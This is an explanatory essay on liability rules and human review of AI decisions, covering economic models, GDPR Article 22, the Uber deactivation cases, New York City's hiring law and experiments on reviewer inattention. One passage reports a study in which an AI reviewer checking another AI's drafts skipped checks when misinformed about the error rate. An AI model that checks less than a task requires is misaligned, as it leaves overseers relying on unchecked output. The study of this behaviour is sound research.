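Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, suppose that the user observes the system's quality but misjudges it. The system predicts whether circumstances are good or bad and is correct with probability a, but the user believes this probability is â, which is higher. Even if the prediction is right, a risky decision may not be worthwhile, and she can make an effort to find out. For example, a doctor might rely on AI to detect a cancer but judge for herself whether the patient would benefit from intensive treatment. The user makes the risky decision if the prediction is favourable and she finds no reason against it.

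Her effort protects others because it stops some decisions that would have caused harm if the prediction was wrong. Let L be the loss from a risky decision in bad circumstances, v the probability that the decision pays off in good ones, and α the user's share of liability. Society wants her to keep making an effort until its marginal cost reaches

(1 − a)(1 − v)L,

but she stops when it reaches

α(1 − â)(1 − v)L.

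With full liability and accurate beliefs, α = 1 and â = a, so the two are equal. If the system is right 90% of the time and she believes it is right 95% of the time, she sees only half the benefit of her effort. The same happens if she believes it is right 99% of the time and the true figure is 98%, so even a small overestimate matters when the system is very accurate.

Without bias, full user liability also leads the maker to choose the right accuracy. As in Hay and Spier's analysis, this works through the price. The model has a single maker, which charges the user as much as the system is worth to her.

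When the user's view of accuracy is biased, she pays the maker what she thinks an improvement is worth. Suppose she sees an increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% as an increase from 90% to 95%. She will pay for only half of it, and the maker will invest too little. If perceived accuracy instead rises faster than true accuracy, she will pay too much and the maker will invest too much. Underinvestment seems more likely for very accurate systems, because perceived accuracy cannot exceed 100% and any overestimate must shrink as true accuracy approaches that limit.

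Moving part of the liability to the maker can help, but it may raise or lower accuracy. When the maker is investing too little, paying some of the damages gives it a reason to improve the system. However, the user takes less care as the system improves, and the maker's liability for part of the resulting harm gives it a reason to invest less. Obidzinski and Oytana cannot say in general which effect is larger. When the maker is investing too much, a share of liability lowers accuracy towards the right level. The user may then make more effort because the system is less accurate, or less effort because she pays a smaller share of the damages. No split achieves the best outcome, because a user who overrates the system makes too little effort under any split.

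The case for sharing liability therefore depends on whether users overrate their systems. The studies that Obidzinski and Oytana cite had mixed results. Managers relied too heavily on AI advice, radiologists used it too little, and child protection workers showed no significant bias either way. A liable user who underrates the system makes too much effort instead of too little.

Two alternatives also have problems. The law could make the maker liable only if the system's accuracy fell below a legal minimum, but courts would face the usual difficulties of a negligence standard, and a minimum would not stop a maker from investing too much. Correcting the user's beliefs would address the cause directly, but a sole supplier has no reason to tell customers that its product is worse than they think. If there were competitors, they might tell customers this about each other's products.

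### Overrated quality and shared liability in the worked example

Suppose the user in the example is fully liable and believes that the basic design makes only 4 errors per 1,000 decisions, when it actually makes 20. She expects 40 of harm. Careful review appears to save 24 at a cost of 50, and nominal review appears to save 4 at a cost of 10, so she does no more review than the law requires. She also refuses to pay 60 extra for a better design, because it could save her at most 40. The total cost is 200 if the law requires no review and 190 if it requires review but accepts nominal review. The requirement is worth having, because it prevents 20 of harm at a cost of 10, but careful review would reduce the total to 130.

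The user's beliefs don't have to be exactly right for her to review properly. She would review the basic design carefully if she expected it to make more than about eight errors, so she would still do so if she believed it made 10, half the true number.

Now suppose the maker and the user each pay for half the harm. The user's expectations are accurate again, but she cannot see which design she is getting. Each cell shows what the two parties pay, including the maker's extra design cost and the user's review cost.

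| Design | User does not review | User reviews carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Maker 100, user 100 | Maker 40, user 90 |
| Better | Maker 85, user 25 | Maker 70, user 60 |

This arrangement has two stable outcomes, in which neither party can save money by changing only its own choice. In one, the maker supplies the better design and the user doesn't review, for a total cost of 110. In the other, the maker supplies the basic design because it expects careful review, and the user reviews carefully because she expects the basic design, for a total cost of 130. The option of nominal review doesn't change these outcomes, because the user always has a cheaper choice. Which outcome occurs depends on what each party expects of the other.

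A law that succeeded in making reviewers careful would settle those expectations on the worse outcome. The maker would know that reviewers would catch 60% of the errors, so it would supply the basic design. If the parties had started from the better outcome, harm would rise from 50 to 80 and the total from 110 to 130. H₁ would exceed H₀ even though every reviewer did the job properly.

With an overconfident user, splitting liability equally lowers the total cost from 200, under full user liability, to 110. The maker knows she will not review voluntarily, so it chooses the better design, which costs it 85 compared with 100 for the basic one. It will make this choice as long as it pays more than 40% of the harm. Sharing liability is thus a strong remedy for overconfidence in this example, but only because the better design is worth having even without review.

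### Models with other assumptions

The maker may also decide how much control to leave to the user. Chen and Hua study this choice for products such as self-driving vehicles in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024). They distinguish ordinary accidents from an extreme risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. Charging the maker more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if the maker does less research. A well-designed rule can be fully efficient when the research reduces the AI's general risk, but not when the research targets the extreme risk. In the later version of the paper, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better than liability in that case. Their argument gives some support to legal limits on autonomy, though mainly for catastrophic harm and not for wrongly refused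 loans.

In *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, Langlais and Li (2024) model a robot that runs autonomously in some conditions and under human control in others, and a court can verify which conditions applied. The maker is responsible for maintenance in autonomous mode and the user for taking care in human-driven mode, so neither can rely on the other's care. Strict liability and negligence both lead each party to take the right care, but distortions arise in how many robots a monopoly sells and how much it spends on research. Replacing strict liability with negligence for the maker increases both, and under some combinations of rules the monopoly sells too many robots and invests too much. In the published version, Langlais and Li (2025) report that the ranking of the rules depends on the size of the market and that strict liability for both parties never dominates. These results apply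 less well to oversight mandates, which usually have a person supervise the machine while it works, so that both parties' care affects the same decision.

Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, find two efficient liability arrangements for medicine. One combines strict liability for makers with fault-based liability for doctors, which they describe as the approach of the EU's AI Liability Directive, a proposal withdrawn in February 2025. The other makes the doctor alone fully liable. The second result agrees with Obidzinski and Oytana's model without bias but conflicts with De Chiara and colleagues' finding that a maker with hidden quality and no liability invests nothing. Their earlier paper, Chopard and Musy's *Market for artificial intelligence in health care and compensation for medical errors* (2023), examines how dividing compensation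 between doctors and makers affects accuracy and price competition when two makers sell systems of different quality.

Obidzinski and Oytana rule out a negligence standard for the user because her mental effort can't be observed, and fault-based liability for doctors has the same weakness. A medical record can show whether a doctor ordered a second test but not how hard she thought about the AI's advice. A fault rule is therefore likely to encourage precautions that leave a record more than those that don't.

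## When a completed review shields someone from liability

A fault rule rewards precautions that leave a record, as a completed review does. The review can therefore serve as a liability shield, a rule or practice under which the fact of human review protects someone from paying for harm. The user can cite the review to show that she checked the output, and the maker can argue that the user should have caught the error. Review can also exempt the whole system from a law that covers only decisions a machine makes alone. These shields affect precaution differently.

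### Protecting users who check

De Chiara and colleagues analyse a conditional liability rule under which an expert who follows the AI's advice without checking it pays for any harm. If she checks and harm still occurs, the maker pays. The rule gives the expert a reason to check and the maker a reason to improve the system.

Conditional liability also leads the expert to check more often than society would want. A fully liable expert gains from a check only when it stops her making a mistake. Under conditional liability, the check also transfers the damages to the maker. How often she checks depends on what a court can find out.

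The same illustration as before, with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2, shows the difference. Suppose a court can learn what the check found. An expert who exposed a hallucination and went ahead anyway would have no defence, so she plays safe. If the check finds nothing, she goes ahead at the maker's risk. She then checks a favourable signal as long as the system's reliability satisfies

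ρ ≤ (m(qd − V) − k + qH) / (m(qd − V) − k + qH + 2(1 − q)k) = 3.56/3.84 ≈ 0.93.

There is no lower limit in this case. She checks and acts on systems so poor that a fully liable expert would ignore them.

Now suppose the court can learn only that she checked, so the shield protects her whatever she found. Without useful advice, her expected loss of reputation is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, less than the 4 she gains, so she takes the risky option even after exposing a hallucination. The check prevents no harm and only shifts liability. She still checks whenever a favourable signal leaves more than a 1% chance of bad circumstances, because the check costs 0.2, which is 1% of 20. This condition holds up to a reliability of about 0.95.

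The model gives the following results. The last column shows the net benefit to society per case when baseline reliability is 0.5.

| Who pays for harm | Reliability at which the expert checks | After exposing a hallucination | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.14 to 0.89 | Plays safe | 1.12 |
| Maker | Never | – | 0.99 |
| Maker if the user checked, and courts can learn the result | Up to 0.93 | Plays safe | 1.19 |
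| Maker if the user checked, but courts cannot learn the result | Up to 0.95 | Goes ahead anyway | 0.86 |

Conditional liability is the best of these rules if courts can learn what the check found and the worst if they cannot. In a related general result, De Chiara and colleagues prove that if courts can verify that a check took place, pure user liability can be the best rule only when the expert has little reputation at stake and courts cannot verify what she found. Anonymous staff who process large numbers of claims probably fit that description. De Chiara and colleagues also warn that litigating these questions may be unreasonably expensive even where the evidence exists.

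The rule also has a weakness when the system's reliability is above the upper limit, because the expert would rather take a small risk of paying damages than do the work of checking. Since she hasn't checked, the maker owes nothing and has no reason to invest. The rule then works like pure user liability, even though the maker's investment is worth more than the user's checking at high reliability.

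Some checking is wasteful at any level of reliability. If the risky option is worth taking even without advice, a favourable signal cannot change the expert's decision, so checking it is useful only as a shield. When courts can learn the result, a check transfers the damages only if it finds nothing wrong, so the shield is worth most to the reviewers who are worst at finding errors. Suppose that circumstances are bad with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3 and that reliability is 0.5. An expert who exposes 80% of hallucinations would save 0.14 on average by checking, which is less than the cost of 0.2, so she doesn't check. One who exposes only 10% would save 0.64, so she does.

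### Any recorded review as a defence

In the running example, where amounts are in thousands of dollars per 1,000 decisions, suppose that any recorded review protects the user from liability and that the maker pays for the remaining harm. The user chooses nominal review, which costs her 10, because careful review would cost 50 and protect her no better. The maker expects to pay 180 in damages with the basic design, but only 105 with the better one (60 for the design and 45 in damages), so it supplies the better design. The total cost to the user and the maker is 115.

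That is only 5 above the lowest possible total, even though the review costs 10 and prevents just 5 of harm. Almost all the improvement over the basic design comes from the maker, which can afford to pay and can't avoid it. Shielding the user therefore does limited damage as long as someone else remains fully liable.

The shield does more damage when careful review is worth having. If each error cost 20, the better design and careful review together would give the lowest possible total cost, 150. The user would still choose nominal review, because it would shield her just as well, and the total would be 160. At the other extreme, if the system made fewer than one error per 1,000 decisions, she would stop even nominal review, because paying for those errors would cost her less than 10. The maker would then be free of liability.

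### Residual liability for the maker

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule that protects careful users without requiring a check for its own sake. A negligent user pays for the harm she causes, and a negligent victim bears his own loss. If both took due care, the maker bears the residual liability, whether or not the product was defective. This is a three-party version of the rule that makes a maker strictly liable unless the user was negligent.

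The rule covers machines over which a person has some control, even if the person only responds to warnings. It applies to harm from the machine's decisions, such as when a surgical robot cuts out healthy tissue it has mistaken for a tumour. It does not apply if a car hits someone because its brakes failed, since that would happen whoever was driving.

The difference from conditional liability is clearest with a very reliable system. A user who skips a check that isn't worth its cost is not negligent, so the maker remains liable and keeps investing. In the running example, due care with the better design requires no review, so the total cost is the 110 the maker pays for the design and the remaining harm.

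Guerra and colleagues write expected harm as

wzpL / r,

where w is how much users use the machine, z is how much victims expose themselves to it, L is the loss from an accident, and r is the maker's spending on research. The probability term p falls as users and victims take more care. When they take due care, the maker minimises r + wzpL/r. It therefore invests until wzpL/r² = 1, the point at which another dollar of research prevents exactly a dollar of harm.

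This formula shows how much of the benefit of human care can come as lower research spending. If wzpL is 10,000, the maker spends 100 and expects 100 of harm. If users then prevent 60% of accidents, wzpL falls to 4,000. The maker cuts its spending to about 63, and expected harm also falls to about 63, a drop of 37% rather than the 60% someone might expect. The spending cut is efficient because research has less harm left to prevent.

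The rule works even if buyers don't know how safe a system is, which avoids the main weakness of user liability. In the running example, a maker that bears the remaining harm would have to charge 200 for the basic design and 110 for the better one, so a buyer who looks only at the price will choose the safer system.

Careful users and victims pay nothing when an accident happens, so they have no direct reason to limit their activity. Guerra and colleagues suggest that makers charge a fee for each use equal to the expected harm it adds, zpL/r. Makers that sell AI as an online service already meter its use. In the example, the firm gains 80 from automating each batch of decisions, so a price of 110 per batch would stop it from automating them. Victims who have no contract with either firm would not face this price, which Guerra and colleagues accept as a second-best result.

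Guerra and colleagues assume that courts know what due care is and can tell whether the user took it, and they leave imperfect information about care to later research. They also assume that makers compete with each other. These assumptions matter more for oversight than for many other precautions. No legal system had adopted the rule when they wrote, so they describe its likely effects as theoretical conjectures.

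Residual liability partly addresses the problem of proof. A residually liable maker doesn't have to pay if it can show that the user was negligent, so it has a reason to build in ways to record evidence, such as a dashboard camera in a car or a decision log in a surgical robot. Similar logs could show that a reviewer approved a case after three seconds or never opened the file. But the maker has much less reason to record evidence against itself, such as signs that its display was confusing or that its warnings were usually false alarms.

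### When the law asks for too much review

A court or legislature can also set the standard of care too high. Suppose the law protects the user in the running example only if she reviews carefully, and that the maker pays for whatever she misses. With the basic design, careful review costs her 50 and saves her 200 in damages. With the better design, careful review and paying damages each cost her 50, so careful review is never the more expensive choice.

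Her review reduces what the maker gains from the better design. If nobody reviewed the decisions, that design would save the maker 150 in damages. After careful review, it saves only 60, by cutting damages from 80 to 20. The better design costs 60, so the maker gains nothing by supplying it. The total cost is 130 with either design.

The stricter standard can increase harm. If the maker chooses the basic design, harm is 80, compared with 45 when the law accepted nominal review. If the maker chooses the better design, harm is 20, but society spends 50 on review to prevent 30 of harm.

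The right standard depends on the design and the stakes. If each error cost 20, requiring careful review would produce the best total, 150. Guerra and colleagues would hold the maker strictly liable, partly because courts have little information about how much research is worthwhile. Their rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a better system needs less review, and a court therefore needs much of the same information to set the user's standard.

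### Protecting makers because someone else should have checked

An AI developer can also try to use human review as its own defence, arguing that it supplied a tool while a person made the decision and should have caught the error. Some developers publish disclaimers that acknowledge their models' imperfections and urge users to verify the output. De Chiara and colleagues note that these disclaimers may waive part of the developer's responsibility.

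If a court accepts this argument, the firm responsible for an error pays nothing because a reviewer failed to notice it. The user bears the loss whether or not she could have prevented it, which amounts to pure user liability. In the running example, the total is 110 if the user can see the system's quality and 130 if she can't.

The AI Act could make such a defence easier to present, because it lets makers pass some oversight measures to users, but the defence might still fail. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive prevents makers from contracting out of their liability to victims. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the directive also includes duties to disclose evidence, as well as presumptions that can help a victim prove a defect in a technically complex product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

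The worst case arises when the same review protects both firms. Suppose the user owes nothing because she recorded a review, and the maker owes nothing because a human reviewed the output. The user then does only nominal review, the maker supplies the basic design, and the total is 190, of which victims bear 180. Protecting the user alone led to a total of 115, so protecting the maker as well adds 75. A legislator who wants to reward users for reviewing should therefore make sure that the maker is liable for the loss when the user is not.

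### Laws that apply only to "solely" automated decisions

Some laws apply or not depending on whether a human is involved in the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. People subject to these decisions also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

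Adding a reviewer can remove all these duties. In the running example, nominal review costs $10 per decision, so a firm that would pay more than that to comply has a reason to add a nominal reviewer instead. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that most AI systems probably fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. They add that the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have created the same incentive, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. Firms could gain by saying a system had a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. Their argument is conceptual, and Wilson and colleagues do not measure how many firms do this.

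The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the gap in a case about credit scores. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The maker of an AI system might similarly argue that the user's reviewer made the decision.

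In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would let firms get around Article 22 by splitting a decision into a calculation and a formal approval. It would also leave applicants without an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank usually wouldn't have the information. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

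This test depends on how much the output influences the result, so a bank employee's signature alone does not defeat it. It also places duties on the firm that produced the score and understands it best. But the ruling depends on the finding that refusal almost always followed a low score. A lender that departs from the score more often can better argue that it does not draw strongly on it, even if those departures make its decisions worse. Courts will also have to decide where the rule stops applying between "almost all cases" and occasional influence.

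### Uber's reviewers

A Dutch court had already examined what reviewers did in a case against Uber. The company had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that two members of its risk team then examined other facts and decided. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence for three of the drivers in April 2023, according to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them respond.

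The court accepted that a human had intervened in the fourth driver's case, because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that, for the other drivers, the court found Uber hadn't shown that its Kraków team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint reports that the court also noted that Uber hadn't made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

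The court therefore put the burden on the firm to show that its review was genuine, and didn't accept internal procedures as sufficient proof. An interview is better evidence than a signature, and it may also improve the decision, since a driver can supply facts that the software lacks. But a firm could interview every driver and still follow the software every time. The court was deciding whether a person took a real part in the decision, which is easier to establish than whether that person would have caught an error.

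In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar practices, which breached Article 22 and the company's duty to inform drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that it was the second-largest fine ever under the GDPR.

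Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

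A fine of that size makes having no reviewer expensive, but it gives firms less guidance on how good the reviewer must be. It also came long after the harm. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, dates the original complaint by more than 170 drivers to 2020. An employer that adopts weak human review now may reasonably expect it to go untested for several years.

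### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has a similar boundary. Employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a human decision. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

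For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish that decision. Some may not have used such tools.

Weak enforcement is another explanation. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The low numbers therefore can't show how many employers relied on human involvement to escape the law. Because employers decide in private whether they are exempt, it is hard to tell those who evade the law from those it doesn't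 cover.

### Tests of meaningful involvement

The usual reply to these criticisms is that courts and regulators can require a person's involvement to be meaningful. The conditions BDK Advokati draw from the Uber judgment, such as the authority to change the decision, are close to those Green found in policies on meaningful input. European data protection guidance also treats a purely symbolic human role as insufficient. On this view, a firm that assigns a powerless clerk to approve a machine's decisions remains subject to the law.

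The European Commission has taken a similar position on the AI Act. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with sensitive uses from the high-risk category, and therefore from the duty of human oversight. Bauer reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output. Without such a rule, a firm could avoid the duty to provide capable oversight by adding a token reviewer.

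Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, objects that a regulator cannot easily verify whether a reviewer can override the system effectively. The regulator can see that a firm appointed and trained someone, but these procedures are a poor guide to that ability. The objection is strongest for reviewers who have formal authority but too little time or information to use it. It is weaker where staff need a manager's permission to disagree or where the software cannot record a different decision, because an inspector can check for both.

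Tests of meaningful involvement therefore close the gap when reviewers have no power, but not when they have power and seldom use it well. A stricter test can also be wasteful. If an exemption required careful review in the running example, the cost of qualifying would rise from 10 to 50, and a firm with the better system would waste 20 by reviewing carefully just to qualify.

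## Why reviewers pay less attention as systems improve

A reviewer with full power to overrule a system may still have little reason to examine its output. Suppose the system makes an error with probability e, a check exposes an error with probability m, the reviewer bears a loss of b for each error that gets through, and a check costs her c. Checking is worth her while only if

e × m × b > c.

A better system lowers e, and with it the benefit of checking, while each check costs as much as before.

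In the running example, careful review costs $50 per decision and catches 60% of errors. Each error does $10,000 of harm. A reviewer who bears all the harm gains from careful review when the error rate e exceeds 50/(0.6 × 10,000), or about 8.3 errors per 1,000 decisions.

| Share of harm she bears | Errors per 1,000 above which she checks | Basic design (20 errors) | Better design (5 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
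| All | 8.3 | Checks | Doesn't check |
| Half | 16.7 | Checks | Doesn't check |
| 30% | 27.8 | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |
| None | Never checks | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |

Even a fully liable reviewer rightly stops checking the better design, because careful review would prevent too little harm to justify the effort. Inattention is harmful when a reviewer who bears 30% of the loss ignores the basic design, where careful review is worthwhile. Nominal review is not her best choice at any error rate, so if she does it, something other than the harm must be motivating her, such as a rule that requires her signature.

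How much a reviewer checks depends on the error rate she expects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI. A full check of a draft took nine lookups. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. When the true rate was 30% but the instructions gave it as 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the extra misses came from skipped lookups rather than a lack of skill. Human reviewers may behave differently.

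### Paying people to check

Most reviewers are employees who bear little of the harm from the errors they miss, so their employer has to give them an incentive to check carefully. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if the employer cannot observe effort and pays only for accuracy, this incentive becomes more expensive as the system improves. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the system's error rate. More elaborate pay scales may slow this growth but cannot stop it.

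In the running example, suppose careful review costs the employee $50 of effort per decision and her employer pays a bonus for each correct result. With the basic design, her review raises the chance of a correct result by 1.2 percentage points, so the bonus has to be about $4,200. With the better design, her review adds less, so the bonus has to be about $16,700. The employer would owe it on nearly every decision, because nearly all are correct whether or not she looks. Fining her for each missed error would create the same incentive more cheaply, but few employees could pay $16,700, and Yin and colleagues assume that pay cannot fall below zero. The fine would also exceed the $10,000 of harm from an error, because the check it induces isn't worth its cost.

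Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described an earlier version of this problem. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their work, says that firms may respond by delaying adoption, accepting occasional failures or choosing a less reliable system, and that oversight costs less when a system fails in predictable places. In the example, if all five of the better design's errors fell within an identifiable tenth of the decisions, careful review of that tenth would cost 5 and prevent 30 of harm. The total cost would fall from 110 to 85, the lowest so far.

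### When reviewers try and still miss errors

Reviewers also miss errors they are trying to find. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, but even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An operator who seldom does the work by hand also loses the skill needed to take over. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying output can take more effort as the output becomes more accurate.

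In the checking rule, fatigue, rare errors and lost skill all reduce m, the share of errors that careful review catches. If that share fell from 60% to 30%, the error rate needed to justify careful review would double, from 8.3 to 16.7 per 1,000. A better system can therefore weaken review both by leaving fewer errors to find and by making each one harder to notice.

A penalty increases b, so it can persuade a reviewer who has decided not to look to start looking. It does not directly change m, because a tired person does not see better when more is at stake. Penalties on the employer are more promising, since the employer sets shift length, caseload and practice time.

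Two experiments are consistent with this limit on incentives. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half the participants were offered a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling and digit errors but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. This suggests that difficulty limited them more than motivation did, although the bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking answers without AI help were 67.3% accurate without a bonus and 68.9% accurate with one, a difference that chance could explain. When people had AI help, a bonus did not reduce over-reliance.

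Beck and colleagues also found that participants rejected fewer figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. Overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Still, a firm that makes staff justify each disagreement with the machine should expect them to disagree less often. Another result fits the checking rule poorly. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start did no better afterwards than those who saw three correct ones, so they may not have adjusted their effort to the error rate.

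### More autonomy, less attention

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, build the loss of attention into a model of liability. In it, a system such as a self-driving car handles some situations alone and hands the rest to the user. The more situations it handles, the less attentive the user is when she has to intervene, and the more harm she does. In their example, intervening also takes effort.

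| Autonomy | Chance the user must intervene | Harm per intervention | Development cost | Total social cost | Maker's profit without liability | Maker's profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

With low autonomy, the social cost is 5 + 0.6 × (40 + 20) = 41, compared with 50 without any system. Expected harm still rises from 10 to 12, because the user intervenes less often but pays so much less attention that the net effect is more harm. High autonomy reduces expected harm to 6.

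A quarter of the users are "naive", meaning they don't foresee their own inattention. They value the system only for the effort it saves, so to sell to everyone, the maker charges 16 for low autonomy and 32 for high. Without liability, the maker earns more from low autonomy, although high autonomy is better for society. Under strict liability, it chooses high autonomy instead.

Strict liability can also slow adoption. The other three-quarters of users, whom Obidzinski and Oytana call "sophisticated", know they would cause harm, and would pay 42 for a highly autonomous system if the maker bore the liability. The maker raises its profit from 1 to 2 by charging 42 and losing the naive users. The naive users then carry on without the system, at a cost to society of 50 each. Liability also leaves so little profit that slightly higher development costs could lead the maker to abandon the product.

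The example is in fact harsher on strict liability than Obidzinski and Oytana report. The maker could earn 5.5 by selling the low-autonomy system to sophisticated users alone, at a price of 26. The social cost would then be 44.5, compared with 41 if users were liable and everyone bought that system. (Liable sophisticated users would pay only 14 for it, which reduces the maker's profit without liability from 11 to 9 but doesn't change its choice.)

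In an extension, the user can choose to pay more attention at some mental cost. She keeps increasing her attention until

(1 − π) × α × (harm prevented by a little more attention) = (mental cost of that attention),

where π is the share of situations the system handles alone and α is her share of liability. This is the checking rule again, with the chance that the system needs her in place of the error rate. Greater liability makes her more attentive, but the effect shrinks as the system becomes more autonomous. Liability is therefore weakest as a spur to attention in the systems that need people least often. If all users are sophisticated, Obidzinski and Oytana find that full user liability is best, because the price already gives the maker a reason to invest. The case for making the maker pay comes from the naive users.

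### The case for a less reliable system

If people relax when a system is good, a firm might prefer a worse one. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows when that preference is rational. In the paper's model, a firm wants to choose the best of several projects. Its AI identifies that project with probability E, and an employee who makes an effort may find a good one herself. Her effort matters less as E rises, so she tries less hard.

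Suppose the AI has the final say and the employee's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the firm as the best one. In the simplest version of the model, she finds it with probability 1 − E, and the firm's payoff, as a share of the best project's value, is

E + (1 − E)² × 0.8.

With no AI, the firm's payoff is 0.80. With an AI that succeeds half the time, it falls to 0.70, because the firm loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. The firm is better off with the AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. A firm with a mediocre AI may therefore want a still weaker one, while a firm that can obtain a nearly perfect AI should use it and let the employee relax. The result also requires that effort respond strongly to the AI's quality and that the employee want roughly what the firm wants.

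Athey and colleagues find that the employee makes at least as much effort when she has the final say as when the AI does, because her own findings then count even when the AI has an answer. This gives some support to the override power that oversight laws require. In the running example, however, choosing the worse system would backfire, because the basic design with careful review leaves 8 uncaught errors, while the better design with no review leaves 5. Careful review would have to catch more than 75% of errors for the basic design to be safer.

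### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 résumés and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

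He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. He told the other three that their AI was right about 75%, about 85% and more than 99% of the time, respectively. Everyone judged four résumés alone and then eight more, using AI if they had it, and got feedback on all twelve. The results cover the remaining 32 résumés, exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

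| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per résumé | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI, and the difference is statistically significant. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the gap in the confidence-weighted score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The weaker AI made recruiters work harder, but there is no clear evidence that the stronger one reduced their effort, since recruiters who used it spent about as long as those with no AI.

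Much of the benefit of the weaker AI came from more experienced recruiters. They tended to rely more on their own judgment, which helped when the AI was often wrong but hurt when it was almost always right.

The economist Jason Collins instead concludes in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks of this kind. He points out that recruiters working with the 85% accurate AI were right only about 74% of the time, and would have done better by simply following it. Results from the group with the nearly perfect AI support this, because its members still got about 15% of their decisions wrong by overruling correct advice. His argument is weaker where the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, such as what a candidate said in an interview.

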